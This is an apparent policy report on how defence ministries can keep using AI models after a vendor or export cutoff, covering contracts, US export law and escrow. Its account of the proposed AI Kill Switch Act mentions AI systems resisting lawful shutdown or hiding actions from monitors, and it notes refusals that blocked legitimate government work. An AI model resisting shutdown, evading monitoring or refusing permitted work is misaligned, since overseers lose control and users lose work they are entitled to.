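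Hidden faults are the hardest danger to assess. The California court noted that the government had never explained why its own testing wouldn't find them, and that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. Both points are fair, but nobody can test every prompt a model might be given, so a fault that appears only in rare circumstances could get through. Any closed model carries this danger, and a customer can reduce it by keeping the previous version ready to reinstall.

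Anthropic didn't use any of this leverage. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and the department ended the relationship. It still wanted six months to make the switch. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* suggests that this was mainly because people who rely on the model need retraining, which takes much longer than the minutes needed to swap one model for another on a classified network.

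### OpenAI's deal and the demand for irrevocable rights

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place, so the memo is weak evidence about the agreement.

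A safety layer's effect on continuity depends on who operates it. A vendor that runs filters able to block requests as they arrive has more control over daily use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, because Anthropic's two limits were only contract terms. A vendor can therefore accept "all lawful uses" in its contract and still keep more practical leverage than one that insists on exceptions, if its model works only with a filter or server that the vendor controls. If the department runs the filters on its own network, the vendor loses most of that leverage.

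In January, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, which stops a vendor from objecting to a particular use. US procurement officials have also sought irrevocable rights to use the AI systems that the government buys, which would stop a vendor from ending the licence.

An irrevocable licence would be valuable to a customer that already holds the weights. For example, it would let the Pentagon keep running an installed copy of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic without breaching a contract. But it wouldn't supply a missing decryption key or give the customer access to a model that runs only on the vendor's servers. On its own, it also wouldn't oblige anyone to train a successor.

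*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that the answer is open weights. A government that holds the weights can keep using the model whatever happens to the vendor's policies, finances or cleared staff, and the vendor cannot withdraw it. Grogan considers it counterintuitive but correct that the most open kind of model gives a government the most control.

Much of this is right. The government can retrain an open-weight model to remove a refusal like the one the CDC encountered, hire any competent engineer to maintain the system, and make as many copies as it likes. It doesn't need to negotiate for a key. A permissive licence is also nearly irrevocable in practice, because the developer can't recall the files.

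The claim that only open weights will do is harder to defend, because the Pentagon's Claude was a closed model and Anthropic couldn't withdraw it by changing a policy. Grogan's argument applies much better to a model that customers reach over the internet than to one already installed on a classified network. A government with enough bargaining power could get most of the same security from a closed model by demanding readable weights, a permanent licence and permission to retrain, though that would be a lot to ask of a vendor.

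Open weights don't guarantee access to the next version either, since a developer can publish one model and withhold its successor. Grogan notes that the leading open-weight reasoning models in early 2026 came mostly from China, which makes them an awkward foundation for American or allied defence systems. There were American alternatives, such as the version of Meta's Llama that Scale AI was offering the Pentagon as early as 2024.

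Grogan also understates how much quality a buyer gives up with open models when he writes that they have reached the frontier. In April, while the legal fight was under way, the US National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. The agency would have had little reason to risk that embarrassment if a free open model could have produced the same results. RUSI found in June that the gap had narrowed sharply in cybersecurity, but that closed models were still better at the hardest work, reasoning out how to exploit a flaw.

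Open weights are the surest way to meet a defence ministry's demand for permanent use of a model, but they are much less reliable as a way to get the best model. A ministry that wants both therefore needs an open-weight model and a closed one.

### Allied ministries on American clouds

Allied governments have been buying the same kinds of systems. AWS provides a cloud for British intelligence agencies. NATO's communications agency and the IT company that serves the German armed forces have both chosen Google's air-gapped cloud. In April 2026 a think-tank report warned that European defence clouds remain exposed to an American "kill switch".

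The phrase covers several dangers that the Anthropic case helps to separate. A properly isolated cloud has no connection through which an official in Washington or an engineer in California could shut it down, which is Google's best answer to the charge. But if AWS staff run the British cloud, as they run the company's American Top Secret regions, the US government could order AWS to tell them to stop work, without needing a connection. Local staff with security clearances could refuse to turn off the machines, but they would still be employees of an American company.

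Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight any suspension order in court, but those promises are less useful to an army than to a business. Anthropic's lawsuits took more than five months to produce a first final judgment, and the second judgment reached the opposite result.

A ministry whose own staff run its isolated cloud would keep its installed model after such an order. The Pentagon would have been in roughly the same position if Anthropic had withdrawn.

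But the Pentagon can put pressure on Anthropic that no foreign ministry can match. Hegseth could threaten to commandeer Claude under the Defense Production Act, and Trump could threaten prosecution if the company didn't help with the transition. The US government also grants the security clearances Anthropic needs for this work. The company estimated the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. If the Dutch or Polish defence ministry banned Claude, Anthropic would lose a customer and some prestige.

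An allied ministry has to keep both the vendor and Washington content. The Pentagon, by contrast, doesn't need an export licence to receive an American model, and the US government is unlikely to order a vendor to stop supplying it. The vendor and Washington may also be in dispute with each other. In June, according to RUSI, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but the government still defended the designation in court and won in September. These conflicting signals would have made it hard for an allied official to judge whether Claude was a safe long-term choice.

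The US government's power over vendors has limits. Hegseth's threats didn't get him an unrestricted Claude, and he ended up excluding the model he had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". Compulsion might have worked better for keeping an old service running than for getting a company's best engineers to build a new one. An ally lacks the US government's ability to punish a vendor severely for refusing. That ability doesn't reliably secure compliance, but it would matter a lot during the months the ally needs to move to another system.

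Anthropic also built a separate product, Claude Gov, for American national security agencies. A foreign ministry that receives the ordinary commercial model could run into refusals like the CDC's, and Anthropic may not be allowed to fix them after a cutoff. The ministry should therefore include its most sensitive legitimate work in its acceptance tests and have the vendor correct any refusals before any cutoff.

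The Pentagon can try to threaten a vendor into meeting its demands, but an ally has to rely on its contract and on physical possession of the model. The contract should let the ministry keep running the installed version after a dispute and require the vendor to keep providing support for a set transition period. It should also state that any limits on use are contractual, with no hidden technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude worked this way, so an ally can cite them as a precedent.

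## The legal right to keep using a copy after a cutoff

A ministry can have the weights, the key and trained staff and still have no right to run the model. Its contract with the vendor sets the terms of use, and the export law of the vendor's country limits where the copy can go and who may have it. A bank, or the local company behind a partner-run cloud, can't easily ignore the contract or the export law, because the vendor could sue it and the US government could cut it off from American suppliers.

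### What a licence grants and when it ends

A licence is permission to use something under stated conditions. A term licence ends on a fixed date. A perpetual licence has no end date, but the vendor can usually still terminate it if the customer breaks the terms, for instance by not paying. The vendor can't withdraw an irrevocable licence at will. A customer worried about a cutoff wants a licence that is both perpetual and irrevocable. Vendors have reasons to refuse, since the power to end a licence protects their renewal income and gives them a remedy against misuse.

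Several other clauses can interrupt or end the customer's use:

- A suspension clause lets the vendor stop the service for a while without ending the contract, for example after a security breach.
- A termination clause sets out when either side can end the contract and how much notice it must give.
- A compliance-with-law clause requires both sides to obey the laws that apply to them. After an export order, the vendor can cite it as a reason for stopping.
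- A deletion clause requires the customer to erase its copies when the licence ends.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a section on "Licensed Materials", meaning software, code and other files that customers install on their own machines or private clouds. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates the new section to 2 June 2026 in *Licensed Materials Termination and Deletion Obligation*. That was ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

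The definition doesn't mention model weights, but "data, and/or other works" is probably broad enough to cover them. OpenAI seems to have written the section mainly for helper programs, because customers may use the materials only with its services or to connect to them. A customer with weights on an isolated network would need different wording, at least to make clear that it may run them without a connection.

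Under these terms the customer may copy, install and use the materials on its own systems during the contract's term, but may not modify, redistribute or sublicense them. The licence ends when the contract's term does "or upon written notice to Customer", and the section doesn't require OpenAI to give a reason or a minimum period of notice. The customer must then permanently delete every copy. If OpenAI supplied a closed model on these terms, it could end the right to run the model by written notice, and the customer would have to delete any offline backups as well as the copy on its server.

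A contract could also expire with little warning. In a 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement, the order form sets the length of the term and whether it renews, and either side must give notice of non-renewal at least 30 days before the next term starts. That would leave a ministry that had spent a year approving a model very little time to replace it.

A customer that negotiates better rights can still lose them under the vendor's standard terms. OpenAI's service terms, for example, override the customer's main agreement wherever the two conflict. A ministry that has secured a ten-year licence should therefore make sure its signed contract prevails over the terms on the website, including later versions of them.

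OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is perpetual and irrevocable and lets users modify and redistribute the files.

Google's claims about how long its platforms can run disconnected describe the equipment and don't establish whether a buyer may legally keep using Gemini. The buyer still needs a licence that lets it run Gemini for as long as the equipment works. It should also check whether the contract includes the powers to give notice and require deletion that OpenAI's terms contain.

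### Clauses to ask for

A customer's most useful protection is a fallback licence, which lets it keep running the installed version after the subscription ends. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, gives customers who have subscribed for a year a perpetual licence to an older version, without later updates. A closed-model vendor could do the same for a named version of its model. A vendor worried about losing renewals could limit the licence to cases where a government order, or its own decision to leave the market, ends the service.

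The buyer should secure as much as possible through clauses that don't require the vendor to do anything after a cutoff. A vendor that has promised to keep sending updates may have to break that promise when its government forbids delivery. But if the contract already gives the buyer the right to run the model, and the buyer already has the files and the key, the vendor has nothing left to do.

| Clause | What it should achieve | Nearest public precedent |
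|---|---|---|
| Fallback licence | The customer may keep running the installed version, with no end date | JetBrains' licences; US procurement officials have sought irrevocable rights to AI systems |
| Limit on deletion | The duty to erase copies doesn't apply when a foreign order caused the termination | Open-weight licences, which contain no such duty while the user keeps to the terms |
| Notice and transition | Several months of warning and support before a voluntary withdrawal | The US government gave agencies six months to move off Anthropic's models |
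| No remote disabling | No timer, expiring key or required connection can stop the model | Anthropic told a US court it had no "kill switch" in the Pentagon's copy |
| Narrow suspension | The vendor stops only what the law forbids, and contests the order | Microsoft and AWS have promised European customers to contest suspension orders |
| Freedom to maintain | The customer may replace machines, retrain the model and hire other engineers | Apache-licensed open models |

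The precedents are weaker than a buyer would like. No vendor of a leading closed model appears to have announced a fallback licence for a foreign customer. Anthropic's statement about the Pentagon's copy describes how the system works, but a foreign ministry would find a promise that its own copy will work the same way more useful.

Most customers have had much weaker rights than this. Businesses and governments in allied countries that lost Anthropic's models in June had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) has since advised companies that rely on advanced models to review their vendor contracts and contingency plans for a sudden loss of access.

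The buyer should also change the compliance-with-law clause. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid any use that violates "any applicable laws" or the company's own policies. This wording is normal, but it could lead to a dispute about whether a US order applies to a ministry in another country. The contract can specify that the host country's law governs the customer's use and that its courts make the final decision. This won't exempt anyone from US export law, but it keeps the vendor from treating an export dispute as a breach of contract by the customer.

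### How US export law follows the weights

The US Export Administration Regulations cover three kinds of movement:

- An export sends an item out of the United States. Giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology also counts, which is how the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.
- A re-export sends the item from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer changes the item's user or its use within a foreign country, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains.

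These rules still apply to American software and technology abroad, unless the owner has published it, as developers of open-weight models do. Most items don't need a licence for most destinations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which ones do, mainly through a control list in which each entry has a code.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added closed model weights to the list under the code 4E091. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, but exempted weights that anyone could download. Engineers commonly estimate the operations used in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. By that estimate, a model that uses one trillion parameters on every token would reach the threshold with about 17 trillion tokens of training data (10^26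 ÷ (6 × 10^12)).

The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) allowed organisations based in listed countries, all close US allies, to receive model weights without an individual licence if they stored them in a facility that met the Bureau of Industry and Security's security guidelines. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips under US control, and fine-tuned or compressed versions of them, so a ministry that retrained its copy on its own documents would still have been subject to the rule.

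Companies were supposed to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Commerce Department's press release described the rescission as "announced" on the department's web page but "initiated" in the PDF. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that Commerce had only stopped enforcing the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

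The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters in 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The bureau added that it had never enforced the rule, so the risk of prosecution over an old delivery seems low. A customer that received closed weights between May 2025 and November 2026 should still ask the vendor for a record of the legal basis for the shipment.

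4E091 was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he relied on other powers. BIS still has those powers and could send another letter at any time. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could also define which models concern it and publish a control in a temporary category of the list. Buyers would then at least know in advance which models an order might cover.

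Akin Gump notes that BIS has also warned that it may put foreign parties that act against US security interests on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods, "even where no violation" has taken place. The warning concerned help with training models for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. An allied ministry is an unlikely target, but a private contractor that depends on American chips would take the possibility seriously.

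### A lawful copy and a later order

Suppose a Dutch ministry receives a closed American model with every necessary permission and installs it on an isolated network. A year later, Commerce sends the vendor a letter covering that model, like the letter of June 2026. The ministry wants to know what it may still do with its copy.

A foreign organisation that already has a copy of the model can make a good argument that it may keep using that copy. The June letter required a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers, and none of these takes place if the same people go on using the same copy for the same purpose. The letter was also addressed to Anthropic, which had to stop providing the model, and it didn't order foreign organisations to delete anything.

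The regulations do contain a broader ban, General Prohibition 10, which can stop someone from using, storing or servicing an item if they know that an export violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. A lawful delivery before the order shouldn't trigger that ban, but an unlawful transfer afterwards could. If the ministry gave a copy to an unapproved contractor, the ministry's suppliers might refuse to work on the system at all.

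BIS's treatment of chips gives some idea of how it might handle equipment already in use. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance on advanced chips that some data centres abroad had acquired without a required licence. The guidance allows "bona fide operators" to keep using, storing, disposing of and servicing those chips "until further notice". Baker McKenzie, a law firm, reads this as apparent relief from General Prohibition 10, and notes that BIS didn't define a bona fide operator. The guidance is somewhat reassuring because BIS chose not to shut down working data centres, even though the chips had been acquired without a licence. But it applies only to chips, and BIS could withdraw it at any time, so it is a poor basis for a ten-year plan.

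The table shows how the ordinary definitions apply to the ministry's other choices, assuming the order requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer the model to any foreign person.

| What the ministry wants to do | Would it need a US licence? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the model for the same work | Probably not | A strong reading of the definitions, but no court has applied them to weights |
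| Reload it from its own backup onto a new server | Probably not, if the user and purpose stay the same | The same |
| Move it to another of its buildings in the Netherlands | Probably not, on the same condition | The same |
| Give a copy to another Dutch agency or a contractor | Yes | The definition of a transfer is clear |
| Use it for a very different purpose | Probably | A change of use is a transfer, but it is hard to say where a new use begins |
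| Send a copy to its embassy in Oslo | Yes | The definition of a re-export is clear |
| Receive a new version of the same model | Yes | This is a new export |
| Receive a decryption key from the vendor | Probably | The rules treat handing over a key much like handing over what it unlocks |
| Receive a patch for the operating system | It depends on the order's wording | The patch is a separate item |
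| Have an American engineer repair the server | It depends on the order and on what the engineer shares | Lawyers would disagree |

The decryption key could matter most in practice. If the machine needs a key from the vendor at each restart, the ministry may have a valid right to use the model and still lose access to it at the next power cut, because the vendor needs a licence to send the key.

Replacement engineers from a European company would be easier to arrange than visits from the vendor's staff, but the ministry shouldn't let them take a copy away. It could let them work on the machine under supervision, without access to readable weights. It should also check their nationalities, since US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a citizen of a third country as a re-export to that country.

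Spare chips come under separate rules, which BIS tightened in November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt, though the exporter must still report to BIS. A Singaporean agency that runs Gemini on its own machines would now need US permission to import spare accelerators, while Google might not need it for machines it owns. Owning the hardware can therefore make it harder for a customer to keep a system running.

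All of this depends on how BIS has traditionally read its own regulations, and the June letter departed from that reading. Mayer Brown observes that the letter treated remote access as an export and apparently also treated the model itself as controlled technology, without identifying the product or process that technology was needed for. (The regulations list "models" as an example of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly didn't refer to AI.) If Commerce carried this approach further, it could argue that the ministry makes a new transfer whenever it gives another employee access. That argument seems a stretch, but officials could make it in a letter before any court had considered it.

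Courts have settled very little here. HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and that the company negotiated instead of challenging the order in court. The law firm thinks cooperation may work faster than a lawsuit. That is sensible advice for a vendor, but it means the company with the best case may never bring it, leaving foreign customers to plan around untested rules.

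A buyer can reduce the legal uncertainty before delivery. If the vendor needs a licence, the buyer should ask for one that explicitly covers continued use, local backups, repairs by named contractors and replacement keys, and keep a copy of its conditions. If the vendor thinks it needs no licence, the buyer can ask for that opinion in writing. Neither would fully bind a future administration, but officials would have to withdraw a specific permission, which is harder than restricting something that had never been addressed.

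### What changed in 2026

The US government began to influence which customers get new models first. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary review that lets developers show the government an advanced model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Later that month, according to HSF Kramer, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI agreed, gave the government the participants' names, and described the arrangement as a short-term step towards wider release. Mythos 5 also returned first to approved American organisations.

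A foreign ministry that wants a new model on its own site may therefore need to pass the government's informal review of early customers and obtain any export licence required for the weights. Neither requirement affects an older model that the ministry already has. The practical response is to take delivery of a model once it is in general use and accept being a version behind.

HSF Kramer also noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect customers' citizenship and nationality. With that information, Anthropic could keep American customers connected during another order like the one in June. Doing so would remove some of the domestic pressure to end the order quickly, so foreign customers might wait longer than 18 days.

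#### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), could affect isolated copies more directly. It would make the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access and shut the system down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July.

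It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. After a serious incident, the department could order a shutdown or a milder measure. These incidents include a system resisting a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage by behaviour its developer didn't intend. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day.

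The bill doesn't settle whether a vendor must be able to stop a copy on a customer's isolated machine. It defines a covered company as one that operates a system and offers it through an interface, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism". This fits a cloud service, but a vendor could argue that it doesn't operate a copy installed on a Dutch ministry's own machine, and the ministry wouldn't earn $500 million from that copy. However, the bill requires the company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which a cautious vendor might read as every copy of its model. When the department updates the definitions each year, it would also have to consider how companies make their weights available, so it could later extend the definitions to installed copies.

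On the wider reading, the Act would make it hard for American companies to sell truly isolated models. They would have to add expiring keys or some other way to shut the models down, the very thing a customer planning for a cutoff most wants to avoid. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that exempts copies controlled by an approved foreign host or lets the host perform the shutdown. The bill does contain some useful protections for customers. The department must consider the danger to critical infrastructure, and it can consider measures such as moving users to an earlier version of the model.

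The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, which looks ambitious. If it fails, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post in November and will control the House in the new Congress. In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, in September but did not get it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

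#### Export promotion, and China

The administration also wants allies to buy American AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, calls for exporting the country's "full AI technology stack", including chips and models, to countries willing to join an American alliance. An executive order the same month created a programme in which groups of companies can propose complete packages for export and seek government support.

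These policies give a foreign buyer some leverage. A ministry can argue that allies will buy the full stack only if they can keep using it during a dispute, and ask for long-term permission as part of a package. But the plan's general goal gives the buyer no rights, and the same administration issued the June order less than a year later, so the buyer needs the permission in the licence for its own system.

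A customer that switched to Chinese models would still be exposed to export controls. China has reportedly consulted on controls over model weights, and it already has laws it could use. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. With new controls on weights, Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are both more capable and more politically exposed as a fallback than many people assume. A customer that relies on them should download the full weights and the serving software now, and keep copies of the licences.

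### What the host country could change in its own law

A host government can strengthen a customer's position under its own law, though it can't make an American company deliver anything from the United States.

One option is a blocking statute, which forbids local companies to obey certain foreign laws. The European Union has had one since 1996, aimed mainly at US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It applies only to listed foreign laws, which don't include US export controls on AI. If the EU added them, the statute could bind a local cloud operator or an American provider's European subsidiary, but not the parent company.

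A blocking statute also leaves local companies unable to obey one government without breaking the other's law. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered whether a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary could cancel an Iranian bank's contracts to comply with US sanctions. It held that a national court could annul such a cancellation, but not if this would cause the company disproportionate losses. A company that depends on American chips and software would surely argue that its losses would be disproportionate. The statute might still delay a local operator's withdrawal by some months, which could be useful.

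A compulsory licence would help more if the weights were already in the country. Such a licence lets someone use another party's protected property without consent, in return for payment. Governments mostly use these licences for patents, especially on medicines. Companies protect model weights mainly through secrecy and contracts, and perhaps copyright, so an ordinary patent law wouldn't be enough. Parliament could instead let a customer keep running a lawfully delivered model when a foreign order has interrupted the contract, as long as the customer pays the usual fee into an account for the vendor. This would protect a bank or hospital that can't ignore its contract as a ministry might, but it wouldn't help a customer who lacks the key needed to run the model.

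Some governments could go further and requisition a copy from a local operator, or take control of the operator itself. The Netherlands took a similar step in September 2025, when it used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. A country that seized an American model would probably still need American chips, cloud services and security patches, and the US government could restrict all of them.

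A vendor that expects a government to override its licence has a reason to deliver only encrypted weights with short-lived keys, or to keep the model in a data centre abroad. Broad powers to seize or copy models could therefore leave local customers with less custody than they would have without such powers, even before any crisis. A narrow law that protects continued use of an existing copy, requires payment to the vendor and forbids making more copies would give vendors much less to fear. The government should pass it before its ministries start negotiating, so that vendors can account for the risk in their prices.

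## How source-code escrow works

A vendor that won't leave a readable copy of its model on a customer's site may still agree to deposit one with a third party that both sides trust. Software companies have made such deposits since the 1980s. They usually sell a program in compiled form, which a computer can run but people can't easily read, and keep the source code that programmers write and edit. Raymond, in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, compares the compiled program to a restaurant dish and the source code to its recipe. A customer who has only the compiled program depends on the vendor for any changes to it.

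An installed payroll program keeps running after its maker closes down. The customer needs the source code only when a bug appears or the tax rules change, so it can usually wait some weeks for a custodian to release the code. A customer who uses a closed AI model over the network loses access as soon as the provider stops running it, so some parts of the usual escrow agreement are a poor fit for model weights.

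### The three-party agreement

Escrow London, a custodian with British and American companies, publishes templates that anyone can download. Its American template for hosted software, the *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021), has the usual three parties: the software company is the depositor, the customer is the beneficiary, and Escrow London holds the deposit. Other agreements let several customers share one deposit and split the cost.

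The vendor has 20 business days after signing to upload the source code, system images and the documents needed to build the product. It must also supply any passwords and encryption keys, a list of the hardware and tools required, and the names of the people who know how the product works. Those names could be useful after a bankruptcy, when the people may be looking for work. If the product contains another company's code, the vendor needs that company's written consent to deposit it, and the customer must get its own licence for that code after a release.

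The vendor has to deposit a new copy after each release and send new passwords as soon as they change. Many custodians now copy the files from the vendor's code repository automatically, often every day.

The customer can ask for the deposit after any of five events:

- The vendor seriously fails to support the product and doesn't fix the problem within ten business days of a written complaint.
- The vendor accepts a receiver or signs its assets over to its creditors.
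- Bankruptcy proceedings begin, unless someone else started them and the vendor gets them dismissed within 60 days.
- The vendor closes, or stops licensing or maintaining the product in breach of its contract.
- The vendor sells its rights to a company that doesn't offer the customer similar protection within 60 days.

None of these events covers a government order, so an escrow of model weights would need a separate event for that. The list also leaves out a vendor lawfully ending the main contract. In the British version, Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020), the customer's escrow rights end with that contract unless someone disputes its ending within 30 days. A vendor that can end a licence by written notice, as OpenAI can under its terms for installed materials, could therefore also cancel the customer's claim to the deposit.

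Under the American template, a release goes like this:

1. An officer of the customer sends Escrow London a sworn or notarised declaration that one of the events has happened, with supporting facts.
2. Escrow London emails a copy to the vendor. The vendor has ten business days to send "Contrary Instructions", a certificate stating that the event didn't happen or that it has fixed the problem.
3. If the vendor doesn't object, Escrow London releases the deposit within another ten business days, provided it has received its fees.
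4. If the vendor objects, Escrow London keeps the deposit. Either side can then ask for an arbitrator, who decides from written documents whether the event had occurred. The loser pays the arbitrator's fees.

An uncontested release can therefore take 20 business days, or four weeks, longer than the June 2026 outage. A contested one takes longer, and the template sets no deadline for the arbitrator's decision. The vendor can block a release, at least temporarily, with a single signed certificate, because the custodian doesn't judge who is right. Frank McGinn, a lawyer who worked with the American custodian Iron Mountain, explains in Iron Mountain's *IDG research* that customers sometimes wrongly expect the custodian to settle the dispute. The procedure works best when the vendor has collapsed and nobody is left to object.

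After a release, the customer gets a "worldwide, royalty-free, irrevocable, freely sublicensable, non-exclusive license", but may use it only to keep receiving the benefits of its original contract. The vendor still owns the code, and the customer must keep it confidential. Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014) explains that the right to use released code typically lasts as long as the original licence, including any renewals the customer is entitled to. A customer with one year left on its subscription should therefore settle how long the right will last before signing. It may also want explicit permission to develop the software further, which techUK lists as an optional extra in one standard contract.

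The software contract and the escrow agreement can also conflict. In 2015, FilmFlex, a video-on-demand company, took an escrow dispute with its supplier Piksel to the High Court in London. *Giving meaning to source code escrow agreements* (2015) found that comparatively few such disputes had reached the courts before then. With so little case law, it makes sense for the two contracts to state which one prevails.

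The customer also depends on the custodian. Under the British template, Escrow London can leave on 60 days' notice for any reason, and its liability can't exceed the annual fees. NCC Group's *Terms and Conditions for Escrow Services* (2018) set a much higher limit of £2.5 million, but excuse the company from releasing material where that would breach export controls. Custodians can also fail, as World Escrow did in 2024, according to Prolific North's *Escode takes on customers from bankrupt World Escrow*. Escode combines NCC Group's escrow business with Iron Mountain's, which NCC bought in 2021, and in January 2026 NCC announced the sale of Escode to funds run by a private equity firm, according to Escode (2026). Over a ten-year deposit, the custodian could easily change owners several times.

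### Testing the deposit

A custodian can store a deposit for years without knowing whether anyone could use it. Escrow London's basic test checks only that the files open and contain no viruses. More thorough tests cost extra, and Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* describes four levels:

| Level | What the tester does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists the contents and looks for build instructions and the necessary tools | The code may not build |
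| Compile test | Recreates the developer's working environment from the deposit and builds the program | It may be a different version from the customer's |
| Binary comparison | Compares the rebuilt program with the one the customer uses | It may match but fail to run properly on other machines |
| Full usability test | Installs the rebuilt program and checks that it works | Later updates may be incomplete |

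The tester should work away from the developer's office and without the developer's help, because the customer will be working that way after a release. Developers often leave out build instructions and third-party tools by accident, and they may not notice because the tools are already on their own machines. A customer who discovers the gap after the developer has closed may have nobody to ask.

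Iron Mountain found that over 76 per cent of the deposits it analysed were incomplete, 92 per cent needed more input from the developer before they would compile, and 38 per cent had no configuration or build instructions. The 92 per cent figure is the most worrying, because missing instructions matter much less if the program compiles without the developer's help.

These numbers need some caution because Iron Mountain was selling the tests. Its estimate of incomplete deposits ranged from 66 per cent in *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* to 80–90 per cent in a directory entry for the company. It verified only about half of its deposits, and those may have differed from the rest. Still, even the lowest estimate is about two-thirds, so unverified deposits probably fail often.

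Testing costs little compared with losing an important system. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) quotes £1,500 to more than £15,000 for verification, on top of £1,400 to £1,850 a year for storage and administration. However, Escrow London and NCC Group both state in their terms that their test reports don't guarantee a working product.

### How often customers get their code

Releases seem to be rare. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, argues that many customers may not need escrow at all because releases are so infrequent. During the recession of 2009, NCC Group told Out-Law News that it had made 150 per cent more releases than in 2008, but that percentage doesn't show how many releases it made. Neither source establishes what share of deposits custodians release, or how many of the released deposits were usable.

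There are a few success stories, again mostly from people in the business. ASIS International's *With It You Get Escrow* (2005) describes a company called Trans World, whose software developer unexpectedly went out of business. Trans World had paid to have the deposit verified and had everything it needed to rebuild and maintain the program. Iron Mountain gives the example of a publishing company that got the source code from a failed start-up and hired some of the engineers who had written it. Having them must have made it much easier to continue the work.

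A deposit can also be useful even if it is never released. John Boruvka of Iron Mountain says that customers can use the possibility of a release as leverage when a vendor neglects its support obligations. According to Raymond, vendors dislike escrow partly for this reason. Small software firms often accept it anyway because a large customer won't buy without it, but a leading AI company with more demand than its computing power can serve has much less reason to.

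### When the vendor goes bankrupt

When a vendor goes bankrupt, its other creditors have a strong motive to challenge a release. The outcome depends on the law of the country where the insolvency takes place.

In the United States, a bankrupt company's trustee can reject a contract under which both sides still have duties to perform. In 1985 a federal appeals court let a technology company reject a licence it had granted to Lubrizol, leaving Lubrizol with a claim for money but no right to the technology. Congress reversed that result with *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

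Under section 365(n), the customer can treat a rejected licence as finished and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the contract and any extension it is entitled to. If it keeps its rights, it must go on paying royalties without deducting its own claims. The trustee must hand over licensed material that the contract promised, and must not stop the customer from getting it "from another entity", such as an escrow custodian. The section also protects rights under any "agreement supplementary" to the licence. Escrow London's American template therefore states that it is supplementary to the main contract and cites section 365(n).

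The protection has several limits:

- The trustee doesn't have to maintain or improve the product, and the customer has no right to anything the vendor creates after the bankruptcy filing, according to Covington's *How insolvency laws impact IP licences* (2024). The customer therefore keeps a frozen copy.
- The material must physically exist on the day of the filing. Raymond takes this from the Senate report on the 1988 law. If the vendor never made a deposit, the customer can't require the trustee to create one.
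- The customer needs a licence that the vendor has already granted. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor’s Bankruptcy* (2009) warns that a promise to grant one when the vendor goes bankrupt is probably unenforceable.
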